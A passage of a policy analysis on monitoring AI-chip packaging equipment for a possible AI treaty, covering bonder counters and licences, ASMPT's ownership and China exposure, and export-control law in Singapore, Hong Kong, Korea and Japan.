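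The detectors' record is hard to judge, because a working detector can increase the number of known breaches. The new owner of a locked machine has to call the maker, and some breaches may have come to light this way. In 2021 CISTEC and the machine-tool builders' association told METI that machine tools accounted for almost all breaches of buyers' pledges. The two bodies asked METI not to count a breach when the machine had locked. The exporter would prove this with photographs of the whole machine, its control screen and its serial number.

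In August 2025, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner said a Japanese investigation had found more than 300 Tsugami machine tools missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies. Prots, in *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*, reports that about 30 had turned up in Russia and that nobody could disable them remotely. It is unclear whether they had relocation detectors, which work without a remote link. DMG MORI (2024) says former employees in Russia sold 122 Russian-made machines without the management's knowledge. The company began fitting detectors in Japan in 2006 but did not cover all its factories until 2023, so these machines may not have had them.

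That slow rollout matters for bonders too, because if toolmakers fitted a new device only at the factory, thousands of older packaging machines would be outside the scheme when an agreement began. Toolmakers could add some functions through software updates during service visits, but only if the customer accepted the updates.

A motion lock on a bonder would mainly detect resales and would give no information about output. It could be less strict than METI's version, since packaging plants rearrange their lines and a monitor has little interest in which floor a bonder stands on. In Japan and Taiwan, an earthquake strong enough to trip the sensors could lock a whole hall of machines at once.

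### Three ways to read a bonder

A monitor could receive a continuous stream of data, periodically read a protected counter, or require each bonder to have a licence that expires. Each counter reading would carry a digital signature, a code that the machine computes with a secret key and that no longer matches if anyone alters the reading.

| Design | What it reveals | What it hides | Trust it needs |
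|---|---|---|---|
| Live telemetry | Placements hour by hour, stoppages, lost connections | The final product, and work done offline | The plant trusts the maker's network and staff; the monitor trusts the maker to pass on all the data |
| Signed counter, read at service visits | Total placements since the last visit, and where the machine stood that day | When the plant made them, and for which product | The plant trusts the engineer to read only the counter; the monitor trusts the counter and the engineer |
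| Expiring licence | Which machines somebody wants to keep running | Output during the licence period, unless the licence limits placements | The plant trusts the issuer to renew; the monitor trusts the machine to stop |

Live telemetry would reveal a sudden change fastest. Weekly totals would protect the plant's secrets better than hourly ones and would be enough for most treaty purposes. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a thousand bonders each lost their connection twice a year for innocent reasons, the monitor would have five or six disconnections to explain every day. A state that kept all its packaging lines offline would trigger no disconnection alerts.

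Signed counters suit existing practice better. The engineer is already on site, the bonder needs no outside connection, and the reading can be as short as a serial number, a date and a total. If the total rises from 10 million to 16.1 million in a year, the plant has made 6.1 million placements on that machine. The monitor doesn't need to guess how long a heater lasts, but still has to allow for rejected stacks and other products.

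The plant itself could send the reading, because the signature would reveal any change made in transit. An engineer would then need to visit only occasionally, to check that the counter was in the right machine and that nobody had tampered with it. Readings could therefore continue through a commercial dispute like Hanmi's, when the engineers stay at home.

The idea of expiring licences comes from proposals for AI chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes "offline licensing", studied by the RAND Corporation, in which a chip needs a special licence to operate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists it as one of four main mechanisms, along with location reporting and trustworthy measurements of workloads. Scher and Thiergart discuss a finer-grained version, in which a chip runs only workloads signed by a verifier. They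 estimate that it is two to five years away and warn about tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes hardware-enforced licensing, remote disablement and on-chip metering as still needing research.

Bonders should be easier to license than chips. There are far fewer of them, each already contains a computer, and their makers' engineers visit them. A bonder also leaves finished stacks and worn-out heaters, which an inspector can compare with its records. By contrast, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace of whether a computation was permitted.

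The length of the licence limits how much a plant can make after it stops cooperating. At the illustrative rates used earlier, one bonder with a fresh 90-day licence could stack enough memory for about 6,200 accelerators. A shorter licence reduces that output but makes an accidental stoppage more likely.

A licence could also cover a fixed number of placements, like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. At the same rates, a bonder would use up four 600,000-placement licences a year, and a bonder that stood idle for half the year would use up two. The renewals would then record output without any telemetry.

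A determined state that has the machine in its own building could defeat any of these designs. A signature shows which key signed a reading and that the reading has not changed since, but it does not show that the counter recorded every placement. Seals and inspections can make interference harder to hide, and the monitor can compare the count with heater orders and what engineers see. A plant that falsified one of these records would have to keep the others consistent with it for years. But a state that could replace the bonder's whole control system, or build its own bonders, could avoid all three designs.

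Signed counters look like the best place to start. They give most of the quantity information that telemetry would, and production doesn't have to stop over a dispute or a software fault. An expiring licence adds the power to stop the machine, which is what customers object to most.

### The customer's objections

A memory maker's bonding recipe may take years of trial and error to develop, and its toolmaker often serves its competitors too. Machine logs can also show yield, which helps a rival judge how soon the plant's next product will be ready. Confidentiality contracts and Chinese data law may each restrict what a toolmaker can pass on. Reporting only a count avoids exposing the recipe, but it still reveals sales volume, and the customer has to trust that the software sends nothing else.

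Plants also worry that attackers can use the toolmaker's remote access. SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* reports warnings from speakers at an industry event that toolmakers' accounts often have more access than they need, and that plants often see little of what toolmakers do with it. NY CREATES, which runs a chip research centre in New York State, urged plants to oversee this access continuously. SEMI's *Breaking Point* mentions intruders who got into chip plants through compromised supplier accounts, and ransomware gangs that target the industry because it cannot tolerate downtime. A shutoff command in every bonder would be valuable to steal, while a counter that can only send data out carries less risk.

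Loss of control is the hardest objection to answer, because toolmakers have already used the control they hold. DMG MORI's *Activities in Russia* (2023) says the company cut every outside IT link to Russia to make local operations impossible. Many people would approve of the reason, but a plant manager in another country would still notice that a toolmaker can do this. A commercial dispute could have the same effect. If Hanmi's bonders had needed a monthly licence from the company in April 2025, its quarrel with SK hynix could have stopped the HBM line.

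A licensing scheme could reduce that danger by removing the toolmaker's control over renewals. For example, the monitor could issue them automatically when it received a valid reading, with a reserve of licences held in the plant's own country for emergencies. The customer would then have to trust the monitor, and the states that control it, more than it had trusted the toolmaker.

Some customers will refuse any such device. DMG MORI does not deliver a machine if the buyer rejects the detector, and it says this policy led to about 8 billion yen of cancelled orders in its 2023 financial year. If only Korea required counters, a packaging plant with something to hide would have good reason to buy its bonders from Singapore or Japan instead.

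## ASMPT between Singapore, Hong Kong and China

ASMPT would be an obvious alternative for buyers who wanted to avoid Korean reporting rules. By late 2025 it had supplied about half the bonders that SK hynix used for HBM4. It is less clear which government could make ASMPT report, because the company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, headquartered in Singapore and listed in Hong Kong, and customers in China provide more than two-fifths of its revenue.

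### Ownership and the two Dutch namesakes

ASMPT is easy to confuse with two Dutch companies, ASML and ASM International. ASM International makes equipment that deposits thin films on wafers, and is larger than ASMPT. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was €1,159 million (ASM International, *ASM reports third quarter 2026 results*, 2026), compared with $669 million at ASMPT. In 1975 it started the Hong Kong company that became ASMPT, and in 1984 it founded ASML, the lithography maker, with Philips. ASML has long been independent of both, so its claim to track its EUV machines doesn't show that ASMPT can track its bonders the same way.

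ASM International is still ASMPT's largest shareholder, with 24.55 percent on 30 June 2026, according to ASMPT's *Interim Report 2026* (2026). ASM International's chief executive and finance chief sit on ASMPT's board as non-executive directors. The other large holders are investment firms, including Capital Group with 10.06 percent and BlackRock with 5.48 percent. No Chinese investor appears among the shareholders with 5 percent or more. Beijing's influence over ASMPT therefore comes from the company's business in China and Hong Kong rather than from share ownership.

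### Where the staff and the records are

The Cayman Islands matter least, because ASMPT's registered office there is a post-office box and probably holds no service files. The company's managers work in Yishun, in the north of Singapore, and its Singapore office also leads its research on advanced packaging.

At the end of 2025, about 4,000 of ASMPT's 9,000 employees worked in mainland China, compared with 900 in Singapore and 700 in Hong Kong. The 4,000 include factory workers and researchers, and ASMPT doesn't publish how many are field service engineers. Its subsidiaries make semiconductor equipment in Singapore, Hong Kong, Malaysia and several Chinese cities, but the list of subsidiaries doesn't show which factory makes TC bonders. The location matters for export law because a machine shipped directly from Malaysia to China doesn't pass through Singapore's customs.

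The same list gives some idea of where sales records might be. Shanghai subsidiaries sell to the mainland. A Hong Kong subsidiary, ASMPT Technology Limited, sells semiconductor equipment in Taiwan, and another Hong Kong company handles purchasing and logistics for the group. So Hong Kong may have authority over records about Taiwanese packaging plants, which assemble many of the world's AI accelerators.

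ASMPT has also been rearranging its Chinese business. In August 2025 it put one of its Shenzhen manufacturing companies into voluntary liquidation. In November it sold its 49 percent stake in AAMI, a joint venture that makes packaging materials, to a Shanghai-listed company for cash and shares. In June 2026 it gave up its holding in SWAT, a Chinese subsidiary, for no payment and booked a loss of HK$152.5 million.

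This was more a reorganisation than a retreat. ASMPT still has factories in Shenzhen and Huizhou, and during 2025 it raised the registered capital of its research and manufacturing company in Shanghai from 607 million to 714 million yuan. It also kept 18.99 percent of the company that bought AAMI, now called Shenzhen Leading Semiconductor Industry, and two senior ASMPT managers sit on its board. The stake, which ASMPT could also lose in a dispute with Beijing, was worth HK$4.7 billion in June 2026, about twice its value six months earlier.

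On 30 April 2026 ASMPT agreed to sell its US subsidiary NEXX to a competitor, Applied Materials, according to ASMPT's *Discloseable Transaction* (2026). The base price was $120 million (TrendForce's *Applied Materials to Acquire ASMPT NEXX for $120M* (2026)), and the sale closed on 3 June. NEXX makes deposition equipment for large-area advanced packaging, and Applied Materials (2026) wanted it for building bigger AI accelerators on panels, which are larger than wafers. NEXX's service files presumably went to Applied Materials too, so a monitor that had arranged to get them through ASMPT would have needed a new arrangement with the new owner.

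### How much of the business is Chinese

Customers in China provided 42.2 percent of ASMPT's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 38.1 percent a year earlier. Revenue from these customers rose by 58 percent.

| Customer location | First half 2025, HK$ million | First half 2026, HK$ million | Share of 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,383 | 3,759 | 42.2% |
| Taiwan | 530 | 1,096 | 12.3% |
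| Europe | 737 | 1,057 | 11.9% |
| Malaysia | 296 | 868 | 9.7% |
| Americas | 742 | 838 | 9.4% |
| Thailand | 196 | 528 | 5.9% |
| Korea | 877 | 314 | 3.5% |
| Elsewhere | 488 | 443 | 5.0% |

These figures cover everything ASMPT sells, and 43 percent of its revenue comes from machines that place components on circuit boards. Many of those machines go to plants that make electric cars or servers. ASMPT doesn't break down its Chinese revenue by type of machine, so the 42.2 percent measures how much the company depends on China but is almost useless for estimating how many AI chips China can package. ASMPT also assigns revenue by the customer's location, so a foreign-owned plant in China presumably counts as Chinese.

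The company is considering a sale, joint venture or separate listing for the circuit-board business. The share could then rise or fall sharply, depending on how much of that business is in China, even if no bonders change owners.

ASMPT's dependence on Chinese suppliers is harder to measure. Its five largest suppliers together account for less than 30 percent of its purchases, but the company does not say where they are. It has factories in Huizhou and Shenzhen, so it probably buys a good deal locally.

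### Ordinary bonders and AI bonders

ASMPT attributes the rise in its Chinese share mainly to wire bonders and die bonders. A die bonder fixes a chip to its base before a wire bonder connects the two. Most of the chips these machines package are ordinary chips for cars, phones and power supplies. AI has increased demand for them too, because data centres need many power-management chips, and Chinese contract packaging firms have been running their plants at high utilisation. In the third quarter of 2026 ASMPT reported that orders and revenue for both machines were still high.

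A register of wire bonders would be far larger than a register of TC bonders and much less informative. $100 million buys about 1,700 wire bonders at an assumed price of $60,000 each, but only 50 HBM bonders at the estimated $2 million for a Hanmi machine.

ASMPT's advanced packaging business includes the TC bonders that would interest a monitor, along with other machines. The business brought in $339 million in the first half of 2026, or 30 percent of the company's revenue. ASMPT sells TC bonders for both memory and logic, and the two markets have been moving in different directions.

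ASMPT says its bonders for twelve-layer HBM4 memory were the first to win orders from more than one manufacturer. One customer has adopted another ASMPT machine for samples of sixteen-layer stacks. Repeat orders from HBM makers continued in early 2026, but by the third quarter customers had put off larger investments while they reconsidered how to balance memory density, heat and cost. ASMPT's Korean revenue fell from HK$877 million to HK$314 million, which fits that account, though the company does not explain the fall.

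The older Korean figure also raises doubts about the market estimates. TechInsights put ASMPT's share of HBM bonder revenue at 5.6 percent for the first nine months of 2025, or about $20 million. ASMPT took in about $112 million from Korean customers in the first six months alone. Those customers also bought other equipment, possibly including TC bonders that TechInsights didn't count as HBM machines. But the gap is wide enough that a monitor should ask ASMPT for a list of machines instead of deriving one from market shares.

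Logic has been much stronger. In July 2026 ASMPT received orders for more than 50 "chip-to-substrate" bonders from contract packaging firms, and orders for this type reached a record in the third quarter. These machines work near the end of assembly. By then, the processor and its memory stacks are in place on the interposer, forming a single large block that ASMPT calls a compound die. The bonder joins this block to the substrate, the base of the finished package.

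This step would be unusually easy to count, because an accelerator built this way needs one such bond, compared with 96 for the memory in the earlier example. If a chip-to-substrate bonder attached only 40 blocks an hour, a tenth of the speed assumed for the memory bonders, and ran for the same 6,000 hours a year, it would handle 240,000 accelerators. That is nearly ten times as many as one HBM bonder can stack memory for, so leaving one of these machines out of a declaration would be a serious omission.

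The count would be imperfect because the same machines can package server processors and network chips, and some plants melt all the block's solder in an oven instead of using them. ASMPT also sells other bonders for 2.5D AI packages. Still, a monitor might learn more about accelerator output from ASMPT's records for a few hundred logic bonders than from the records of any HBM toolmaker.

ASMPT does not say how many TC bonders of either type it has sold in China. It has probably sold few there compared with ordinary bonders, since it attributes most of its TC bonder orders to Taiwanese-style logic packaging and HBM, not to Chinese demand. Confidence in this estimate is only moderate because the company rarely names the customers or countries behind its orders.

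### What ASMPT could report

Customers have reasons to stay in touch with ASMPT after a sale. Its warranties run for up to two years, so a plant with a new machine would normally call ASMPT when something broke. Some buyers also receive credits for free spare parts. ASMPT's accounts for 30 June 2026 show HK$181 million of deferred income, most of it for these credits. A monitor that tracked spending on parts would miss the free ones, so it would also need the shipping records.

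The order book gives earlier warning, because a packaging plant orders its bonders months before they can run. A list of unfilled orders would show a monitor where capacity was about to grow. In the third quarter of 2026, ASMPT took HK$169 of new orders for every HK$100 of sales, its highest ratio since early 2021. But customers sometimes cancel orders, and in 2026 some ordered early because delivery times had lengthened.

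### What Singapore could require

Singapore's main export-control law is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. It requires a permit to export, tranship or carry in transit anything on the government's control list, and it also covers controlled technology sent abroad electronically. The list follows those of the main multilateral export-control groups, and these cover several kinds of wafer-processing equipment but apparently not TC bonders. A catch-all rule covers unlisted goods, but only if the exporter knows or suspects a link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or to missiles that can carry them.

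ASMPT can therefore probably ship a TC bonder from Singapore with an ordinary customs declaration. Singapore's government sets the control list by order, so it could add bonders without a new act of parliament. It would have to argue that they belong in a law about weapons and goods with military uses, which might be easier after Singapore joined an AI treaty.

Once bonders were on the list, Singapore Customs would see the buyer and intended use of each planned export. Permit holders must keep their documents for five years, and officers can demand information and inspect premises to check compliance. For example, officers could compare ASMPT's permits with its delivery records in Yishun and ask about any machine that had gone to a different address.

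The Act would be less useful after delivery. It has no general rule on repair visits, and an engineer from ASMPT's Shanghai office who fixes a bonder in Wuhan doesn't export anything from Singapore. The Huizhou factory doesn't either when it sells to a Chinese customer. Singapore's brokering rules cover deals that someone in Singapore arranges between two other countries, so they don't cover a sale within China.

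The powers to demand information exist to enforce the Act, so Singapore probably could not use them to require a yearly report on every heater and service call. It would need a new reporting duty for that. Its Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act is a precedent. Under that Act, companies supply information for Singapore's declarations to an international body and admit that body's inspectors.

A new duty could apply to records that ASMPT's managers in Singapore can obtain, wherever the group keeps them. ASMPT wholly owns the Chinese subsidiaries that make and sell its semiconductor equipment, so the managers could normally order them to send a list of machines. But the subsidiaries might not be able to comply lawfully, because Chinese law restricts what companies may hand to foreign authorities.

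Singapore has shown that it will sometimes act without the United Nations. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it blocked exports to Russia of military goods and of controlled electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment. In 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the machines would end up. But Singapore depends heavily on trade with China, so a rule that singled out Chinese packaging plants would be a much bigger political risk than either step. A duty to report bonders wherever they are installed would be easier to defend.

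### What Hong Kong could require

Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so goods that cross from there into mainland China count as exports. Its Import and Export Ordinance, and the strategic commodities regulations made under it, require a licence to import listed goods as well as to export them, and few places require both. Hong Kong's list also follows the multilateral ones, so TC bonders are probably not on it. If they were, Hong Kong would have a record of each one that arrived from Singapore and each one that left for Shenzhen.

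Ordinary trade data would fill part of the gap. Importers and exporters must file a declaration within 14 days for nearly all goods, listed or not. The declaration includes a description of the goods, their value and the parties involved, though a vague description could hide a bonder among other assembly machines. Customs officers can also examine cargo and demand trade documents.

Hong Kong controls service more narrowly than Singapore would under a new reporting duty. Its licensing rules for goods mainly cover physical shipments rather than software or advice. A separate ordinance bans services that may help someone develop or acquire weapons of mass destruction, but it does not cover the repair of an ordinary bonder.

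The politics are a bigger obstacle than the gaps in the law. Hong Kong enforces UN Security Council sanctions on instructions from the foreign ministry in Beijing. It does not enforce sanctions that other governments impose on their own, and its officials have repeatedly said they have no legal basis to do so. A request from the United States or a group of its allies for ASMPT's Chinese records would almost certainly fail.

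Beijing could also prevent voluntary cooperation. The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document, makes the central government responsible for foreign affairs and lets it decide whether a treaty that China has joined applies in the city. In 2021 Beijing planned to extend its law against foreign sanctions to Hong Kong, then postponed it. It could revive the plan if companies in Hong Kong began reporting on Chinese plants.

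### Would ASMPT report on its Chinese customers?

ASMPT has a strong financial reason to refuse. At its average gross margin of 41.1 percent, Chinese customers contributed about HK$1.54 billion of gross profit in the first half of 2026, more than the whole group's operating profit of HK$1.17 billion. Without those sales, and with overheads unchanged, ASMPT would have made an operating loss. Margins in China may be lower than average, and the company would cut costs, but its board is unlikely to take that risk voluntarily.

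Most of the revenue at risk, however, probably comes from machines that a monitor doesn't need to ask about. ASMPT could report every TC bonder in China and keep its sales of wire bonders and circuit-board machines private. If its TC bonder sales there are small, few customers would have a direct complaint. Beijing could still retaliate against the rest of the business, and Chinese buyers can get ordinary bonders from other suppliers, such as Kulicke & Soffa.

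A legal duty would make reporting easier for ASMPT to justify, because its managers could tell Chinese customers that they had no choice. But China might still punish ASMPT for obeying Singapore's law, to press Singapore to change it.

The argument for ASMPT as a source is that, with 4,000 employees in mainland China, it must know the packaging industry there well. It very likely knows more than Hanmi or Hanwha, whose main HBM customers are elsewhere, though Kulicke & Soffa may know as much about wire bonding. But much of what ASMPT knows concerns plants that package ordinary chips, and a longer list of those plants would not help a monitor much in finding an undeclared HBM line.

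ASMPT's wider presence could help monitors if a state hid a few dozen TC bonders inside a large packaging plant that already had thousands of other machines. ASMPT's engineers would have an ordinary reason to visit, and might notice new clean rooms, unfamiliar bonders or a hall they were no longer allowed to enter. A maker of HBM bonders that had sold nothing to the plant would have no reason to be there. Such sightings would depend on luck, and a local engineer would take a serious personal risk by reporting them to a foreign monitor, so they are better treated as occasional leads than as something a treaty could require.

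Pressure on ASMPT could also leave monitors without this source. The company has sold or given up several businesses since 2025, two of them in China, and it could do the same with its Chinese bonder business if reporting made that business too awkward to own. A separate Chinese company would keep the engineers, customers and files, and Singapore would lose its authority over all of them. ASMPT's existing stake in a Shanghai-listed packaging company suggests one form the deal might take. Under heavy pressure, ASMPT seems more likely to give up the business than to openly defy Singaporean law.

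### What China's consent would change

If China stayed outside a treaty and opposed the reporting, Singapore could probably still obtain records of bonders that left its ports and whatever service data ASMPT kept in Yishun. It would probably not get the service files in Shanghai, and Hong Kong would not help. The reports would be most complete for new machines and get worse as those machines aged or moved. American law might apply to some of ASMPT's products because of their US technology, but that would give Beijing another reason to treat the reports as hostile.

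If China joined the treaty, most of these obstacles would shrink. Beijing could permit the mainland subsidiaries to report and could apply the treaty in Hong Kong. It has applied the Chemical Weapons Convention there through a Hong Kong ordinance that provides for inspections. ASMPT could then report on Chinese plants without choosing between two governments, and its large staff in China would become an advantage.

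The draft by Scher and colleagues assumes this kind of cooperation, since its executive council begins with only the United States and China. But if China consented, it would also declare its own packaging lines and admit inspectors, so ASMPT's records would be a check on those declarations instead of the main source. The records would matter most if China later cheated, but by then the Chinese authorities could pressure local staff to leave a machine out of a report.

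A copy outside China would make that harder. If the mainland subsidiaries sent Singapore a monthly list of serial numbers, locations and service dates from the start, anyone hiding an older bonder would have to explain why it had vanished from the list. Singapore would also still have the copy if China withdrew from the treaty. The list would not include new machines from Chinese toolmakers, which a state planning to cheat would have strong reason to buy.

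China would probably want something in return, and information about Taiwan's packaging plants might appeal to it. ASMPT sells to those plants through Hong Kong, so a rule covering all its customers would give the monitor, and perhaps Beijing, a detailed view of how Taiwan assembles AI accelerators. Taiwan would have good reason to object unless the records went to the monitor without passing through the Hong Kong authorities, and its plants could respond by buying their next bonders from Korea.

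## What Korean and Japanese law can require

Korean toolmakers dominate the market for HBM bonders. Japanese firms make dicing machines, grinders and many of the heaters that bonders wear out, so a monitor would want records from both countries. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), written for the think tank CSIS, compares the export-control powers of Korea, Japan and several other states with those of the United States.

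Export controls can apply to listed items, named buyers, particular uses, and services such as repair. American allies can generally add chip equipment to their own lists without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral agreement on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. A Wassenaar listing needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years.

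Allied governments' powers over services are much narrower. The allies that Allen and Goldston surveyed control services only when the work might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The American rule once had the same limit, but in October 2022 the Commerce Department decided that helping Chinese plants make advanced chips could count as support for such weapons. The allies have not adopted that reading, so a Korean or Japanese engineer can usually repair an unlisted bonder abroad without asking their home government for permission.

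The CSIS comparison is about restricting trade, however, and a monitor mainly needs powers to demand information, which both countries' trade statutes contain. The statutes also contain clauses for carrying out treaties, and these go further than the comparison suggests.

### Which machines are on the lists

Under Article 19 of South Korea's *Foreign Trade Act* (2016), the trade minister designates "strategic items", which companies need permission to export. The minister could previously list only items that the multilateral export-control groups had agreed on. An amendment in force since August 2024 also lets the minister list items agreed through "equivalent" multilateral cooperation, which could mean a deal among a handful of states. An AI agreement that named bonders would probably qualify. The amendment also lets officials inspect how companies classify their products, according to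 Asia Business Daily, so a toolmaker would find it harder to claim that a new entry doesn't cover its machine.

When Allen and Goldston wrote in March 2025, Korea had not yet used the new power for advanced chip technology. By July 2026 the Korean list covered AI chips and chip-making equipment, and the ministry was proposing to expand those entries from 1 September. *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a summary by the law firm BKL, lists the main proposed additions. They include machines that grow silicon layers, lithography tools, protective films for EUV masks and eight kinds of deposition equipment, but no bonders.

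TC bonders therefore appear to be unlisted in Korea, though confidence is only moderate. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) is consistent with this but is weak evidence, because a customer can express interest in a machine even if the seller would need a licence to ship it.

Listing would give exporters duties that continue after the sale. BKL explains that an exporter of a strategic item must check the identity of the buyer, the recipient and the final user before applying for a permit. If doubts arise later about who they are or what they are doing with the item, the exporter must stop dealing with them and consult the licensing authority, even after the sale is complete. It must also consult the authority before agreeing to a resale or re-export. For bonders, this could reveal second-hand sales, but only if the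 owner asks the toolmaker for consent. These duties do not include regular reports on where the machines are.

The Korean Act also covers unlisted goods that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Article 19 lists warning signs for exporters, including a buyer who declines installation, maintenance or training. A treaty monitor could reasonably apply the same test to a plant that buys bonders but turns away their maker's engineers.

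Korea has expanded this catch-all rule to cover many more items. Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026) reports that the number of items needing a catch-all licence for export to Russia rose from 57 in 2022 to 1,402. The government can evidently extend licensing quickly when it wants to. But the Act still ties the rule to weapons of mass destruction, so it would be an awkward basis for tracking memory production.

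A second Korean law, the *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), protects know-how instead of machines. It is meant to stop important technology from reaching foreign states or companies without the government's knowledge. Under Article 9, the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy designates "national core technologies"; there were 76 when Allen and Goldston wrote. Article 11 governs their export, which the ministry can refuse. Korea has repeatedly used the law to keep technology out of China on competitive grounds alone, according to an industry association report that Allen and Goldston cite.

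The core technology list includes assembly and testing technology for advanced DRAM, which very probably covers how SK hynix and Samsung stack HBM. It is less clear whether the list covers TC bonder design. Since 22 July 2025, organisations that hold a core technology have had to register it with the ministry, according to Hwang, Kim and Hong's *A Study on the Legal Improvement of the Registration System*. The register can show officials which organisations hold a technology, but not how many machines use it.

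Japan's export controls took much of their present form after 1987, when US intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers. Japan's *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949) requires permission to export listed goods (Article 48) and to provide the technology for designing, making or using them (Article 25). In 2023 the government added 23 types of chip equipment to the list under Article 48, and in January 2025 it proposed adding 21 more items, some of them chip tools.

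The 23 types of equipment on Japan's 2023 export control list cover cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. They do not include bonders or dicing machines, and Allen and Goldston mention neither in their account of the later additions. Disco can therefore probably ship its saws and grinders, and Yamaha Robotics its TC bonders, without a licence in most cases. Confidence is high for the 2023 list and moderate for the later additions.

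If Japan did list these machines, licensing could produce information without stopping sales. Allen and Goldston cite a Reuters report that Japan would not refuse licences for the 2023 equipment by default, whereas American officials generally refuse them for controlled chips bound for China. If Japan treated these machines the same way, the ministry would have a record of each buyer, and the toolmaker could go on supplying and servicing the plant.

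### Past sales

Japan has the clearer power to ask about past sales. Article 55-8 lets the responsible minister ask anyone who "has undertaken" a transaction under the Act, or any related person, to report on it. The minister can also ask for other information related to the transaction. For a bonder, this might include the serial number and delivery address.

The Act probably applies even to a machine that needed no licence, because its chapter on foreign trade begins with exports in general. If the minister could not ask about the export, the minister could still ask about the payment for it, because a separate chapter covers payments between Japanese residents and people abroad. The request must serve the purpose of the Act, which under Article 1 includes international peace and security.

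Article 68 lets officials enter offices and factories, inspect books and other objects, and question people. An earlier amendment extended inspections to people connected with exporters, such as customs brokers, according to Mondaq's *Japan Implements Amendment of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act*. Officials could learn from a broker's file where a bonder went, even if the toolmaker had lost or altered its own records.

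The penalties are poorly suited to getting information from companies. A company that ignores a request under Article 55-8, or answers it falsely, faces a fine of at most 500,000 yen under Articles 71 and 72. That is roughly $3,000, or three heaters at the price assumed earlier. The person responsible could also go to prison for up to six months, which is a better deterrent. By comparison, a company that exports a listed machine without permission can be fined 700 million yen or more.

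The closest Korean power is Article 9 of the Foreign Trade Act, which lets the minister request data from companies when Korea needs it to honour a treaty concerning trade. It sets no limit on how old the data may be. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would restrict transfers of packaging tools, so it should count, at least in part, as a treaty concerning trade. An agreement that only limited the training of AI models might not. Article 9 itself sets no penalty for a company that refuses.

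UNEP's summary of Korea's Foreign Trade Act mentions separate provisions on reports, inspections and penalties. Korean officials could use these most easily for items that already need permission. Article 24-2, for example, makes traders keep their classification and permit documents for five years, but there are few such documents for an unlisted bonder.

Korea could still reconstruct many past exports without asking the toolmakers. Article 15 lets the trade ministry obtain customs records from other agencies, and there should be a record for nearly every bonder that left the country. Customs codes group bonders with other assembly machines, so officials would have to match the declarations with Hanmi's invoices to tell which ones cover bonders.

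Export records do not include domestic sales, which is a serious gap for HBM. For example, they would not show a bonder that Hanmi delivers to SK hynix in Icheon. Article 9 could cover that sale, since it is not limited to exports. Japan's Act concerns international transactions, so it would probably not cover a grinder that Disco sold to Micron's plant in Hiroshima. As host states, Korea and Japan would have to declare their own packaging lines, and in Japan the monitor would need some other law to get information about domestic sales from the toolmaker.

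If governments could require toolmakers to report past sales, a plant would gain little secrecy by rushing to buy bonders before a reporting rule began. Japan announced its chip-equipment controls in March 2023 and began enforcing them in July. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis showing that Chinese buyers used such delays to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chip-making equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

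### Service and parts for machines already abroad

A replacement part that leaves Japan is an export, so Article 55-8 should cover it. The ministry could ask Disco to list every cutting blade it had shipped to a given plant. Service records are only slightly harder to obtain. Article 25 defines a service transaction broadly, as one that provides labour or a benefit, and a contract to repair a foreign plant's machine fits that definition.

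Article 25(6) also lets the minister require permission for service transactions with foreigners, even those unrelated to weapons of mass destruction, if leaving them unrestricted would prevent Japan from carrying out a treaty. This power is considerably wider than the one Allen and Goldston describe. The government would need a cabinet order, but apparently not a new act of parliament.

A general permit that requires the toolmaker to send a monthly list of visits would be a better way to collect information than a separate permit for each repair. If a plant with a broken bonder had to wait a long time for an official to approve a visit, it would be more likely to train its own technicians. Article 67 allows conditions on permits, provided that they are the minimum necessary.

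The legal basis of the permit would affect how seriously companies took the condition. Breaking a condition of a treaty-based permit carries a civil fine of at most 100,000 yen, well under $1,000. But if the government has listed the machine on security grounds under Article 48(1), breaking a permit condition is a crime. The offender can go to prison for up to three years, and the fine can reach three times the value of the goods, or $6 million for a $2 million bonder. Japan might therefore have reason to put bonders on the security list even if it never intended to refuse a sale.

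Korea's position is less certain. Its Act defines trade to include services that the government names by decree, which include engineering services. Article 11 lets the minister restrict exports, including these services, to fulfil a treaty. If installing or tuning a bonder counts as engineering, Korea could require approval when Hanmi's engineers do that work abroad. Replacing a worn heater looks less like engineering, so a toolmaker could argue that routine maintenance is not covered.

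Listing the bonder would give Korea more control over technical help. Article 19 treats the transfer of listed technology from a Korean company to a foreigner as an export, even if both are already abroad. Yoon & Yang point out that controlled items can include software, blueprints and technical data. A Hanmi engineer who gave Micron new calibration software in Taiwan might then need permission, whereas one who only changed a heater probably would not. For a monitor, though, the heater change is often the better evidence that a machine is in heavy use.

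Korea would again have to rely on Article 9 to request records of past visits. The article refers only to "necessary data", so a treaty that explicitly required service records would make the request much harder to resist.

### Foreign subsidiaries and the chemicals of 2019

Japanese companies have already avoided an export rule by moving production. In July 2019 Japan removed Korea from its list of trusted trading partners and began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals there. Korean chip and display makers depended on these materials. A February 2023 World Bank analysis, cited by Allen and Goldston, found that Japanese firms responded by moving production of the chemicals to their Korean subsidiaries. The move was legal and greatly weakened the controls.

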